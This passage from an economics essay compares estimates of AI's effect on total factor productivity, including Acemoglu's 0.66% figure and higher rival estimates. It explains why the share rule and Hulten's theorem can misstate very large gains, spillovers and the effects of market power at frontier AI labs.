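$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of GDP spent on the tasks AI affects} \times \text{average cost saving on them}.$$

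If firms spend 1% of GDP on bookkeeping and AI cuts that cost by 20%, TFP rises by 0.2%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the same formula. It notes that the TFP gain is the same whether AI replaces the bookkeepers or helps them, although the difference matters a great deal for wages.

Adding Acemoglu's estimate to the earlier figures for the labs would count some gains twice. If a lab improves its model and an accounting firm's costs fall as a result, one can count the gain at the lab or in the bookkeeping, but not in both. Counting it in the bookkeeping works better while firms are only starting to use AI, because a lab that sells almost nothing has almost no weight, even though the work its model could do may already be a large part of GDP.

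### How he gets 0.66%

The formula needs four inputs.

Acemoglu estimates the share of tasks that AI can affect from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks with GPT-4's help. He weights each occupation by its share of US wages and gets 20%.

AI may be able to do a task but cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that computer vision could profitably do 23% of the tasks exposed to it, and Acemoglu applies this figure to all tasks exposed to AI.

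Acemoglu estimates the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average result of two experiments from 2023, one on professional writing and one on call-centre work.

The last input is labour's share of costs. Most tasks also need equipment and buildings, which AI doesn't make cheaper. Labour's share is about 53.5%, adjusted for which industries are exposed, so a 27% saving on labour costs lowers total costs by 14.4%.

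Of every $100 of GDP, then, about $20 goes on exposed tasks and $4.60 on those that AI can do profitably. Saving 14.4% of the $4.60 frees 66 cents:

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066.$$

Acemoglu gets about 0.9% if he includes an experiment in which programmers gained more, or if he allows for further falls in the cost of AI chips.

Acemoglu also thinks 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks. A *hard-to-learn* task depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success, so an AI model has to learn it mostly by copying people. He estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy to learn, and he assumes that AI saves about a quarter as much on the hard ones. This reduces the average saving to $0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.25$, or about 80%, of its earlier value, and the TFP gain to 0.53%. He describes these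 assumptions as speculative.

Some articles give slightly different figures. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* uses 0.71%, which comes from the April 2024 draft. Including hard tasks lowered that draft's figure to 0.55%.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation, the upper bound is about 1.4% to 1.56%. He doesn't count this additional GDP as a gain in welfare, since people have to consume less to pay for the investment.

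This forecast would be almost impossible to check against productivity statistics. The latest revision to a single year's growth in output per hour was 0.3 percentage points, more than four times the annual TFP gain Acemoglu predicts.

### What he leaves out

Acemoglu lists two other ways AI could raise productivity but leaves both out of his estimate. One is *deepening of automation*, where AI improves something that machines already do, such as detecting intrusions on a computer network. He leaves it out because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. This is a weak reason to set the gain to zero, because better AI can still improve tasks that were automated long ago, such as web search and fraud detection. Electricity likewise raised productivity in factories that were already mechanized.

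He also leaves out new tasks, which he agrees could raise productivity by more. He gives three reasons: they are hard to measure, the AI industry is concentrating on automation and advertising instead, and the useful ones may depend on new policies and institutions. In an interview for MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says of the new tasks that generative AI might create for people, "I don't think we know those yet."

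Acemoglu does estimate the effect of harmful new tasks, such as online manipulation. A study of social media that he uses implies about $53 of revenue per user per month and a welfare loss of $19. If AI added 2% to GDP through activities of this kind, welfare would fall by 19/53 of 2%, or 0.72%. This calculation is separate from his 0.66% estimate. But it is odd that he estimates the effect of harmful new tasks without also estimating the effect of beneficial ones.

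He also leaves out AI's effect on science, giving protein folding and the discovery of new crystal structures as examples. He writes that large advances of this sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

This last exclusion matters most for anyone trying to learn about the labs. If research at every frontier lab became ten times as productive tomorrow, all four inputs would stay the same until the results reached customers, and the estimate would still be 0.66%. The labs' research enters the calculation only through their own payroll, which is a tiny part of US wages.

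If the labs later released much better models, AI could do more tasks, firms would find it profitable to use AI for more of them, and the savings would be larger. The calculation would then need new inputs. So the 0.66% estimate isn't evidence against an acceleration in AI research, and an acceleration confined to the labs wouldn't prove Acemoglu wrong.

### Other estimates from the same formula

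The formula multiplies its inputs, so several moderate differences in the inputs can produce a very large difference in the result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. In the MIT Stone Center's comparison, their exposed share is 3.0 times his, their profitable share 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times.

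Korinek and colleagues run three scenarios from 2024 to 2030 rather than making a forecast. GDP ends up 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In each scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because firms need capital to perform the tasks they automate.

They regard their modest scenario as slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and of the same order as the OECD's. The OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, several times what Acemoglu expects. The Congressional Budget Office is closer to Acemoglu and assumes that AI will add 0.1 points a year over the coming decade.

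The largest number in the table comes from Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those that AI does | Gain on each | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% saving | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% saving | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 30 log points | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
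| The same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45 log points | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
| The same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80 log points | 60% | 13.4% in six years |
| Merali | 20% | 100% | 175% more output | 57% | 19.9% in ten years |

Merali ran an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked alone, while others could use one of 13 AI models. On average, AI raised their base earnings per minute by 81%. Because the base pay for each task was fixed, this essentially measures speed. People given newer models worked faster, by about 8% for each year of progress.

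He then assumes that this trend continues and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade. By then, a person with AI would produce $1.813/0.92^5 = 2.75$ times as much as a person without it, a gain of 175%. His estimate is

$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 19.9\%.$$

This is 30 times Acemoglu's figure, but better AI accounts for only a small part of the difference. Merali leaves out the profitability factor, on the grounds that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. This omission alone multiplies the result by 4.3.

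He also uses the productivity gain of 175% where Acemoglu's formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work, so the saving is 64%. Using that figure lowers the estimate from 19.9% to 7.2%, and putting the 23% back as well lowers it to 1.7%. (Converting the gain to log points, as in the share rule, would give 11.5% without the 23%.)

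Three differences multiply to give most of the factor of 30: 4.3 from profitability, about 2.8 from confusing productivity with cost, and 2.4 from larger savings per task. The slightly different labour share explains the rest. Confusing productivity with cost hardly matters when gains are small. For example, a 27% rise in output per hour saves 21% of the time.

The 175% also warrants some caution. Tasks in the experiment took 26 minutes on average, and most participants came from an online recruitment platform. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the speedup was small and could have been due to chance. But the participants had only a basic chatbot, so today's AI agents might do much better on those tasks.

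On analytical tasks, graders rated the quality of the best models' answers above 6 out of 7 when the models worked alone. People using AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of how good their model was, so they made the strongest models' answers worse. If firms let such models work alone, the savings could be larger than any estimate from experiments in which people use the models.

Anthropic published a much higher estimate than Acemoglu's in November 2025, based on conversations with its model Claude. The company calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. *AI Economics* (2026), an online comparison of the two estimates, attributes the whole gap to the time saved on each task.

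That can't be the full explanation. Even if AI did the work in no time at all, Acemoglu's first two inputs and the comparison's labour share of 65% would give a TFP gain of $0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.65$, or 3% over the decade. Anthropic's figure corresponds to roughly 11%, if labour's share is 60% and capital keeps pace with output. Anthropic must therefore also be assuming that people use AI for far more of the exposed work.

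### Which inputs are out of date

The 27% figure is the most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs, because it comes from experiments that were published in 2023 and used the models of the time. Merali's 81% gain in speed, averaged over models up to 2025, amounts to a 45% saving in time. Replacing 27% with 45% in Acemoglu's formula and changing nothing else raises his estimate from 0.66% to 1.1%.

Savings in experiments may not carry over to whole companies, however, as Narayanan's example of software firms suggests.

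The 23% was always a weak input because it is about computer vision. Companies often have to build a vision system for one job, whereas a language model comes ready to use. Language models have also been getting cheaper quickly, so 23% now looks too low on cost alone.

But Merali's 100% is too high for the next decade, since firms also have to reorganise their work and check the results. Aghion and Bunel's 50% seems a more reasonable guess. Combined with the 45% saving, it gives a TFP gain of 2.4% over ten years, which is nearly four times Acemoglu's figure but only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

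The 20% figure may have remained more accurate than the other two. Acemoglu notes that the exposure ratings already allowed for expected improvements in AI and for software that people would build on top of language models.

### The dispute over the method

In a blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) objected to Acemoglu's method, so better inputs wouldn't answer his criticism. He expects much of the gain to come from AI driving the least productive firms out of business, which Acemoglu's paper doesn't consider.

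Cowen also expects large gains from new goods. Before a good exists, nobody can buy it at any price, so its arrival can be worth much more than a small cost saving on an old one. Acemoglu's main model has only one good, so it can't represent this. Cowen is right that both omissions make the estimate too low, but he doesn't calculate by how much. He thinks an increase in TFP growth of about 0.7 percentage points is plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure.

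In June 2026, Acemoglu still put the TFP gain at roughly 0.55% over the next decade and expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. (In the formula, 20% times 23% is 4.6%.) In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*, a February episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, he argued for AI that gives workers new tasks.

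His main argument is that adoption is slow. His July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers?*, gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from the technology for the next twenty years because of a corporate takeover, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. The example supports his point about delays, but it is only one product, and chatbots found users much faster. His own 2024 paper notes that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

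This does not mean Acemoglu thinks AI research has stalled. In posts from the autumn, which Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he writes that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". But he suspects that the labs are producing "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. If so, the savings on hard tasks could stay small even as the models' best results improved.

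### Science after the 2026 results

The exclusion of science has become the hardest part of the paper to defend. Cowen complained in 2024 that he couldn't tell where "new science" ended and ordinary productivity growth began, or whether better software engineering counted as new science. He added that if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15, a ten-year forecast could be correct and still mislead people. AI Frontiers lists whether AI can automate innovation as one of three testable disagreements behind the very wide range of economic forecasts.

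In September 2026, Moll and Imas linked to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. Acemoglu had considered large scientific advances unlikely within ten years, and this one took about two. That doesn't mean GDP will rise. Nobody buys a proof, and the national accounts would record the work at cost. An advance in mathematics may take decades to affect what firms produce, if it ever does. Acemoglu's GDP forecast could therefore still be right, even though his forecast about science now looks wrong.

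Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds little by 2030. They assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so it increases research only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5% higher, new ideas raise TFP by at most 1.05% a year instead of 1.00%. Even in the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is only about a third higher than it would be without AI, and the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger.

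This result depends heavily on the assumption. The model leaves out the possibility that a lab could make several times as many discoveries on the same budget, as well as some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate of the effect of research is likely a lower bound.

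## Why the share rule fails for very large gains

All the calculations so far multiply a gain by a fixed weight. Hulten's proof justifies this only for small gains, because a large gain can change the weight. If AI services become ten times cheaper, customers may spend much less on them or much more, and the share rule doesn't account for either change. Baqaee and Farhi worked out how large the resulting error can be.

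Baqaee and Farhi's "The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks: Beyond Hulten's Theorem" compares Walmart with the electricity industry, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By the share rule, the same fall in productivity in either would do equal damage to the economy. But if Walmart closed, its customers would shop elsewhere, whereas a long power cut would close Walmart and its competitors too.

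### How the weight changes

For a gain that is too large for the share rule but not enormous, a better approximation is

$$\Delta\ln Y \approx D_i\,\Delta\ln A_i + \frac12\,\frac{dD_i}{d\ln A_i}\,(\Delta\ln A_i)^2.$$

The first term is the share rule. The second is the correction, in which $dD_i/d\ln A_i$ is the rate at which producer $i$'s Domar weight changes as its productivity rises. The factor of one half appears because the weight changes gradually, so its average over the gain reflects only half of the change. Since the gain is squared, the correction is tiny for a 1% gain but can be larger than the first term for a tenfold one.

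Baqaee and Farhi show that the change in the weight is

$$\frac{dD_i}{d\ln A_i} = \frac{D_i}{\xi}\sum_{j\neq i} D_j\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{ji}}\right) + D_i\,\frac{d\ln\xi}{d\ln A_i}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the sum of all the Domar weights, about 1.7 for the United States. The number $\rho_{ji}$ describes how producer $i$'s sales change relative to producer $j$'s when $i$ improves and everyone has adjusted. If it is between zero and one, the bracket is negative and $i$'s sales fall relative to $j$'s. If it is exactly one, the ratio stays the same. The sum in the formula adds these effects over all other producers, giving larger producers more weight.

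The last term covers trade between firms. If cheaper AI leads companies to buy AI services instead of doing the work with their own staff, total sales rise relative to GDP, which raises $\xi$, and the gain adds more to GDP.

The formula becomes much simpler if firms buy nothing from each other and labour, the only input, moves freely between them:

$$\frac{dD_i}{d\ln A_i} = D_i(1-D_i)(\theta-1).$$

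The new symbol, $\theta$, is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. Suppose AI services become 1% cheaper relative to everything else. If $\theta$ is 0.5, people buy only about 0.5% more of them relative to other goods, so they spend less on AI than before. If $\theta$ is 2, they buy about 2% more and spend more on AI. Economists call goods *complements* when $\theta$ is below one and *substitutes* when it is above one. When $\theta$ equals one, spending shares never change, and the share rule is correct for gains of any size.

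Baqaee and Farhi tested how much this matters in a simulated US economy with 88 industries, using elasticities below one from earlier research. Oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade, but a large fall in its productivity reduces total output much more than the same fall in retail would, and a productivity gain raises output less. If AI became as essential as electricity, losing it would therefore do more damage than the share rule implies, while improving it further would add less.

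### Oil shocks and Baumol's cost disease

For past events, economists can observe how the weight changed, so they don't need to estimate elasticities. Baqaee and Farhi do this for the oil shocks of the 1970s. The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $31 in 1979, and spending on it rose from 1.8% to 7.6% of world GDP. From 1973 to 1980, growth in oil production fell short of its average by a total of 13%, which they use as the size of the shock.

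With the 1972 weight, the share rule gives a loss of 1.8% of 13%, or 0.23% of world output. With the average of the two weights, 4.7%, the loss is 0.61%. The 13% is debatable, as they acknowledge, but the second loss would be 2.6 times the first whatever figure is used.

The second application covers a much longer period. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what economists now call *Baumol's cost disease*. Suppose factories need fewer and fewer workers to make a television, while a nurse can look after no more patients than before. Nursing becomes expensive relative to televisions. If people won't accept more televisions in place of nursing, a growing share of their spending goes to nursing. The industry that improves fastest then makes up a smaller share of spending, so its gains add less to productivity growth in the whole economy, which slows down.

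Baqaee and Farhi measured this effect by calculating US TFP growth from 1948 to 2014 in two ways. With industry weights updated every year, TFP rose by 68%. With the same productivity growth in each industry but weights frozen at their 1948 values, it would have risen by 87%. The shift of spending towards slow industries therefore lowered TFP growth by about 20 percentage points. Some of that shift may have happened because people buy more services as they get richer, and the calculation doesn't separate this from Baumol's mechanism.

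Growth accountants avoid most of this error by updating their weights every year, but forecasters can't do that because nobody knows what the weights will be in ten years.

### A lab sector with a weight of 0.5%

Suppose the frontier labs sell AI services worth 0.5% of GDP, close to the middle estimate for late 2026. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they sell only to households, that labour is the economy's only input, and that workers can change jobs freely.

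If AI service productivity rises to $A$ times its old level and wages stay the same, the price of AI services falls to $1/A$. With a constant elasticity $\theta$, the cost of what households buy falls from 1 to

$$P = \left(0.005\,A^{\theta-1} + 0.995\right)^{1/(1-\theta)}.$$

Incomes haven't changed, so households can buy $1/P$ times as much, and real output is

$$Y = \left(0.005\,A^{\theta-1} + 0.995\right)^{1/(\theta-1)}.$$

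This is exact, so it also works for very large gains. (When $\theta$ is one, the formula becomes $A^{0.005}$, which is the share rule.)

| Elasticity | Output gain if productivity doubles | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Unlimited | Weight after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.29% | 0.69% | 0.91% | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 1 (share rule) | 0.35% | 1.16% | 2.3% | no limit | 0.5% |
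| 2 (substitutes) | 0.50% | 4.5% | 49.5% | no limit | 4.8% |

For a doubling, the choice of elasticity hardly matters. For a hundredfold gain, the largest figure is more than 50 times the smallest.

With complements, a speedup is harder to see than the share rule suggests. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold gain adds 0.69% to output, the next adds 0.22 percentage points, and all later gains together add only 0.1. Of the 1.0% limit, about 0.5% comes from having as much AI as anyone could use, and another 0.5% comes from the labs' workers doing other jobs once the labs no longer need them.

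Jones (2026) uses a similar example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and he calculates that infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. This matches an elasticity of 0.5 if nobody changes jobs. If the programmers moved to other work, the gain would still be only about 4%.

A speedup is far easier to see when goods are substitutes. By the earlier test, growth has to be 3 points above trend to stand out in a single year. Under the share rule, a sector with a weight of 0.5% would have to become 400 times as productive to raise growth that much. A sevenfold gain is enough if the elasticity is 2, but no gain is enough if it is 0.5, because the sector can then never add more than 1% to output.

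The figures for substitutes also depend on resources moving quickly. In the hundredfold case, a third of all workers end up in the lab sector, which couldn't happen within a year or two. If nobody can change jobs, the tenfold gain adds 2.2% instead of 4.5%, and the hundredfold gain adds 9.2% instead of 49.5%. Real labs also need chips, buildings and electricity, so 49.5% is at best a long-run figure.

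Baqaee and Farhi's correction isn't reliable for gains this large either. At an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that a hundredfold gain would lower output by 0.3%, which is absurd. The correction gives the direction of the share rule's error, but estimating the effect of a very large gain requires the whole curve of output against productivity, which means assuming that the elasticity is constant along it.

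### Are AI services complements or substitutes?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists about growth mainly to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. Acemoglu assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks in his forecast.

The most direct evidence is how much more customers buy when prices fall. For a sector as small as the labs, $\theta$ is almost the same as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates this elasticity at slightly more than one, using daily price differences between companies that offer the same model on OpenRouter.

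The elasticity for AI as a whole is probably lower than for one company's version of a model, because customers can easily switch to another company that runs the same model. Demirer and colleagues warn that they can't fully rule out prices reacting to demand. Their estimate is also short-run, and building a new product around cheaper AI takes more than a few days.

Over longer periods, customers have used lower prices to buy better models. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but OpenRouter's customers kept paying roughly the same average price per token.

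A second kind of evidence comes from studies of production as a whole, which mostly find that capital and older technology are complements to labour. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but notes that it concerns traditional capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a similar estimate by Young, of 0.4 to 0.5.

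*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) models the US economy with AI as a separate kind of capital. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment, which makes the two weak complements. In the model, halving the price of AI capital raises long-run output by about 1%.

If 0.89 also applied to the lab sector above, a tenfold gain would add 1.02% to output, only slightly less than the 1.16% under the share rule. But Luduvice and Pinheiro measure AI by the hardware it runs on, and their price index for that hardware covers 2013 to 2024, mostly before AI agents could do much work on their own.

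This is a serious limitation, because the best argument for substitutes is about what AI may soon be able to do. If AI can replace labour, as Korinek and McKelvey think it may, people's limited time will stop holding back the gains, first in office work and later, with better robots, in physical work.

There is already some evidence of substitution in individual companies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from a US expense platform to track companies' spending on AI and on freelancers hired through sites such as Upwork. The most exposed companies replaced each dollar of freelance work with about three cents of AI. This shows AI can take over particular jobs very cheaply, but it doesn't give an elasticity of substitution for the whole economy.

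AI can replace people completely at some tasks and still complement them in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti model both. Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is below one, because a firm needs all of them. For example, an AI model might write a drug company's trial reports without help, but the company still can't sell the drug until patients have taken it and doctors have monitored them.

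In such a model, the economy-wide elasticity depends on how many tasks machines can take over. If AI gets better only at tasks it already does, the remaining tasks hold back output and the gains shrink quickly. If it keeps moving into new tasks, capital as a whole can replace labour much more easily than the elasticity between tasks would imply. A research speedup could have either effect. It could let a lab answer today's questions at a tenth of the cost, which improves AI only at tasks it already does, or develop a model able to run a whole project, which is closer to moving AI into new tasks.

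The elasticity may also fall over time. *AI and Scale* (2026), published by the San Francisco Fed, models the spread of computer vision, which is expensive to set up but cheap to run. In its projections, AI and labour start as substitutes and become complements as automation spreads. By 2035, automation reaches 23% of firms, which together account for 60% of employment.

It also matters whether one lab speeds up or all of them do. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements, while firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes. AI companies compete for the same customers. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. A lab that pulled ahead on its own could therefore grow very quickly, but much of its growth would come from taking customers from its rivals, so it would add much less to GDP than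 its revenue suggested.

On present evidence, an elasticity somewhat below one seems the best guess for the labs as a group, at least for the next year or two. The share rule would then slightly overstate the effect of a tenfold gain. An elasticity of 2 would require AI to take over a much wider range of work than it does now. That is possible, but data from before 2025 provide very little evidence either way.

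### What the labs' rising share reveals

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. This growth does not prove that AI services are substitutes, even though their share of GDP should be falling if they are complements and are getting cheaper.

A quick calculation seems to support this. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell about 16-fold in 2025 while spending on AI compute rose 2.4-fold. If the lower price caused the entire increase in spending, the elasticity would be about 1.3. But many companies were buying AI for the first time and might have done so even if prices hadn't fallen. The formula for the lab sector assumes that people's wants and the uses of AI don't change, and in 2025 both clearly did.

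The labs' inputs are also growing very fast. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing capacity used for AI in the United States roughly tripled in 2025. A sector's weight can rise because it absorbs more of the economy's resources, even if it uses them no better than before.

The lab sector's weight could rise from 0.5% to 1.0% in at least two ways. In one, its productivity doubles and the elasticity is 2, so customers spend twice as much on AI, and GDP rises by 0.5%. In the other, its productivity doesn't change, but companies that had never used AI decide they want it, and the labs double their workforce to serve them. GDP barely changes, because the new hires were producing about as much in their previous jobs. The labs report the same revenue in both cases.

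Telling the two apart requires comparing the labs' output with their inputs. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the real output of AI services grew 39-fold in 2025. Computing capacity tripled, and output per unit of compute rose about 12-fold. That would be an enormous productivity gain, but the estimate relies on the same benchmark-based price index that probably overstates the economic value of better models.

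A stable share would be just as hard to interpret. Jones shows that information technology's share of US value added has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985, while computers improved enormously. He takes this as evidence that computers are complements, since falling prices offset their growing use. However, with an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% annual fall in technology's relative price would have cut its share to about an eighth of its starting level over 40 years. Either the elasticity was closer to one, or people kept finding new uses for computers.

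The labs' revenue can also understate how much work AI has taken over. When a company replaces a dollar of freelance work with three cents of AI, the labs' sales rise by at most three cents. If the AI does the job equally well, the company or its customers save the other 97 cents, and the freelancer can do something else.

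## How faster AI research would spread to other sectors

Hulten's theorem takes every producer's technology as given. Research changes technology, often for people who didn't pay for the research. For example, Google DeepMind let anyone use the protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold2 model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports Hill and Stein's finding that basic research then increased on proteins whose structures had been unavailable, relative to proteins whose structures biologists already had. Because the predictions were free, they had no sales and therefore a Domar weight of zero, regardless of their value to biologists.

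A *spillover* is a benefit of research that goes to people who didn't pay for it. Spillovers are possible because many people can use an idea at once. While a chip is training one lab's model, it can't train another's, but any number of labs can use the same training method.

A benefit to another company is a spillover only if it raises that company's own productivity. If a lab improves its model and an accounting firm that subscribes to it closes its clients' books faster, the lab's weight already covers the gain. The weight doesn't cover spillovers, which occur if a rival lab works out the same training method for itself or if other accountants copy the firm's new way of working.

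Hulten's formula can include spillovers, because it adds up productivity growth wherever it occurs. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) note in *A Short Note on Aggregating Productivity* that formulas of this kind hold whatever caused the change. Suppose each 1% gain at the labs raises the productivity of every other producer by $s$%. Then

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = \Big(D_{\text{labs}} + s\sum_{j\,\neq\,\text{labs}} D_j\Big)\, g_{\text{labs}}.$$

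With a weight of 1%, the labs directly contribute 0.01% for each 1% they gain. The other producers' weights add up to about 1.7, so if $s$ is only 0.01, spillovers contribute another 0.017%, nearly tripling the effect on the economy. There is no good estimate of $s$ for frontier labs.

### How much of the value inventors capture

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, US innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations as extra profit.

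Dividing a lab's sales by 0.022 to get its true weight, which would make that weight about 45 times larger, is a mistake because most of a lab's sales cover its costs and aren't extra profit. Much of the other $97.80 also reaches customers through lower prices, and the share rule already counts a productivity gain in full whether the company keeps it or passes it on.

Estimates of the social return to research are a better guide to the value that sales don't capture. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) estimates that £1 of research and development produces £5 to £20 of social value. In the middle case, the frontier labs spend about $144 billion a year on their own research. At that rate of return, one year's research would eventually be worth $0.7 trillion to $2.9 trillion, or 2% to 9% of a year's US GDP.

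The range is for research in general, and the labs could easily fall below it. They race each other to similar discoveries, some of which another lab would soon have made anyway, and they try to keep their methods secret.

These benefits also arrive slowly. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, model the increases in research funding that the CHIPS and Science Act authorised. If Congress funded them in full, US productivity would begin to rise within a few years, but the gain would reach 0.2% to 0.4% only after seven years or more. In the peak year, the nondefence part alone would add over $40 billion to output, more than the act's research provisions would cost over a decade. So research can be an excellent investment and still barely change the first few years of productivity data.

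Part of the benefit also goes abroad. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) examine 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. When Congress increased research funding by an amount equal to 1% of the federal stock of research capital, foreign TFP was about 1% higher after 12 years. By their rough calculation, the United States gets only about half of the productivity benefits of its public nondefence research.

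Open scientific publication and trade in equipment may explain much of the spread. Frontier labs publish less than universities do, which should slow the spread. But a lab can sell a new model in dozens of countries on the day it is released, much faster than ideas from a physics department usually travel.

### Market power

Hulten's theorem also requires each good to sell for what it costs to make one more unit. A lab with a better model than its rivals can charge more than that. Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026, and its revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter alone. With a margin that large, its sales don't measure value in the way the theorem assumes. The margin doesn't show that Anthropic overcharges, because the company needs it to pay for research.

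Markups cause the share rule to understate the importance of suppliers. Suppose a cloud company sells $50 billion of compute a year to a lab that has no other costs, and the lab sells its services for $100 billion. If the cloud company becomes 1% more productive, the lab gets 1% more compute and can provide 1% more services, which customers value at $1 billion. The share rule puts the gain at only $0.5 billion, which is 1% of the cloud company's sales. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this with *cost-based* Domar weights, which use a supplier's share of its customer's costs instead of its share of the customer's revenue.

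When companies charge markups, moving workers between them can also have a large effect on output. In the earlier example, the last worker hired added $50 an hour both in a bakery and in an AI company with 100 employees, so little changed when bakers switched jobs. Now suppose the AI company charges twice its costs. Its last worker still earns $50 an hour but produces services that customers value at $100. A 1% productivity gain is worth $100 an hour with the existing staff. If two bakers then join the company, each adds about $50 an hour more than at the bakery, which brings the total gain to about $200 an hour, twice what the share rule predicts.

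The two bakers would move if the elasticity of substitution were 3, but workers could also move the other way. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company would need about half a worker fewer after the 1% gain, and the economy would lose $25 of the $100. Under Hulten's conditions, the elasticity matters only for large gains, but with market power it matters even for tiny ones.

Labour and capital are clearly moving into AI. If AI companies have larger markups than the businesses losing workers and investment, the shift itself raises output, and the share rule underestimates the total gain.

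Market power distorts measured TFP too. A hypothetical lab has $100 million of revenue, $50 million of wages and no other costs. It hires 10% more people and provides 10% more services, so its technology hasn't changed. But wages are only half of its revenue, so a growth accountant who uses income shares credits the new staff with 5% more output and records the other 5% as TFP. A high-markup company can therefore seem to become more productive just by growing. Baqaee and Farhi avoid this by weighting inputs by their share of costs.

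Faster research might reduce the markups themselves. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, a company that makes a discovery has a monopoly until a rival makes a better one. AI makes discoveries easier for everybody, so each monopoly ends sooner. Under some conditions, companies respond to a high level of automation by choosing safer projects with smaller payoffs. If frontier labs did the same, a tenfold increase in results might include less than a tenfold increase in breakthroughs.

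### Treating future output as a separate good

Hulten's theorem can be extended to cover benefits that arrive later. Baqaee and Farhi point out that the same good at different dates can count as different goods in their model. Bookkeeping in 2026 and bookkeeping in 2030 are then two products, and research done in 2026 is an input to the later one.

Suppose a discovery will save $10 billion of bookkeeping costs in 2030 and nothing in any other year. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth $8.2 billion in 2026. If the lab could sell it for that much, the lab's weight in Hulten's theorem would reflect the whole benefit, and the theorem would give the right answer.

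This requires someone to pay the $8.2 billion. A lab that expected to capture 2.2% of the benefit would value the discovery at about $180 million. The extended theorem works if markets price future benefits efficiently, but evidence on spillovers suggests that markets fall far short of this.

Even with perfect prices, the total in this version of the theorem is an index of consumption over all the years in the model, not GDP, so a discovery can raise it a lot before anyone produces more. *A Short Note on Aggregating Productivity* shows that one can also apply such formulas to the producers of a single period. But a discovery that nobody uses until 2030 adds nothing to 2026 output, apart from whatever statisticians record as investment in research. The theorem can account for the future, as its defenders say, but that doesn't help anyone interpret one year's productivity growth.

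### How one research sector speeds up another

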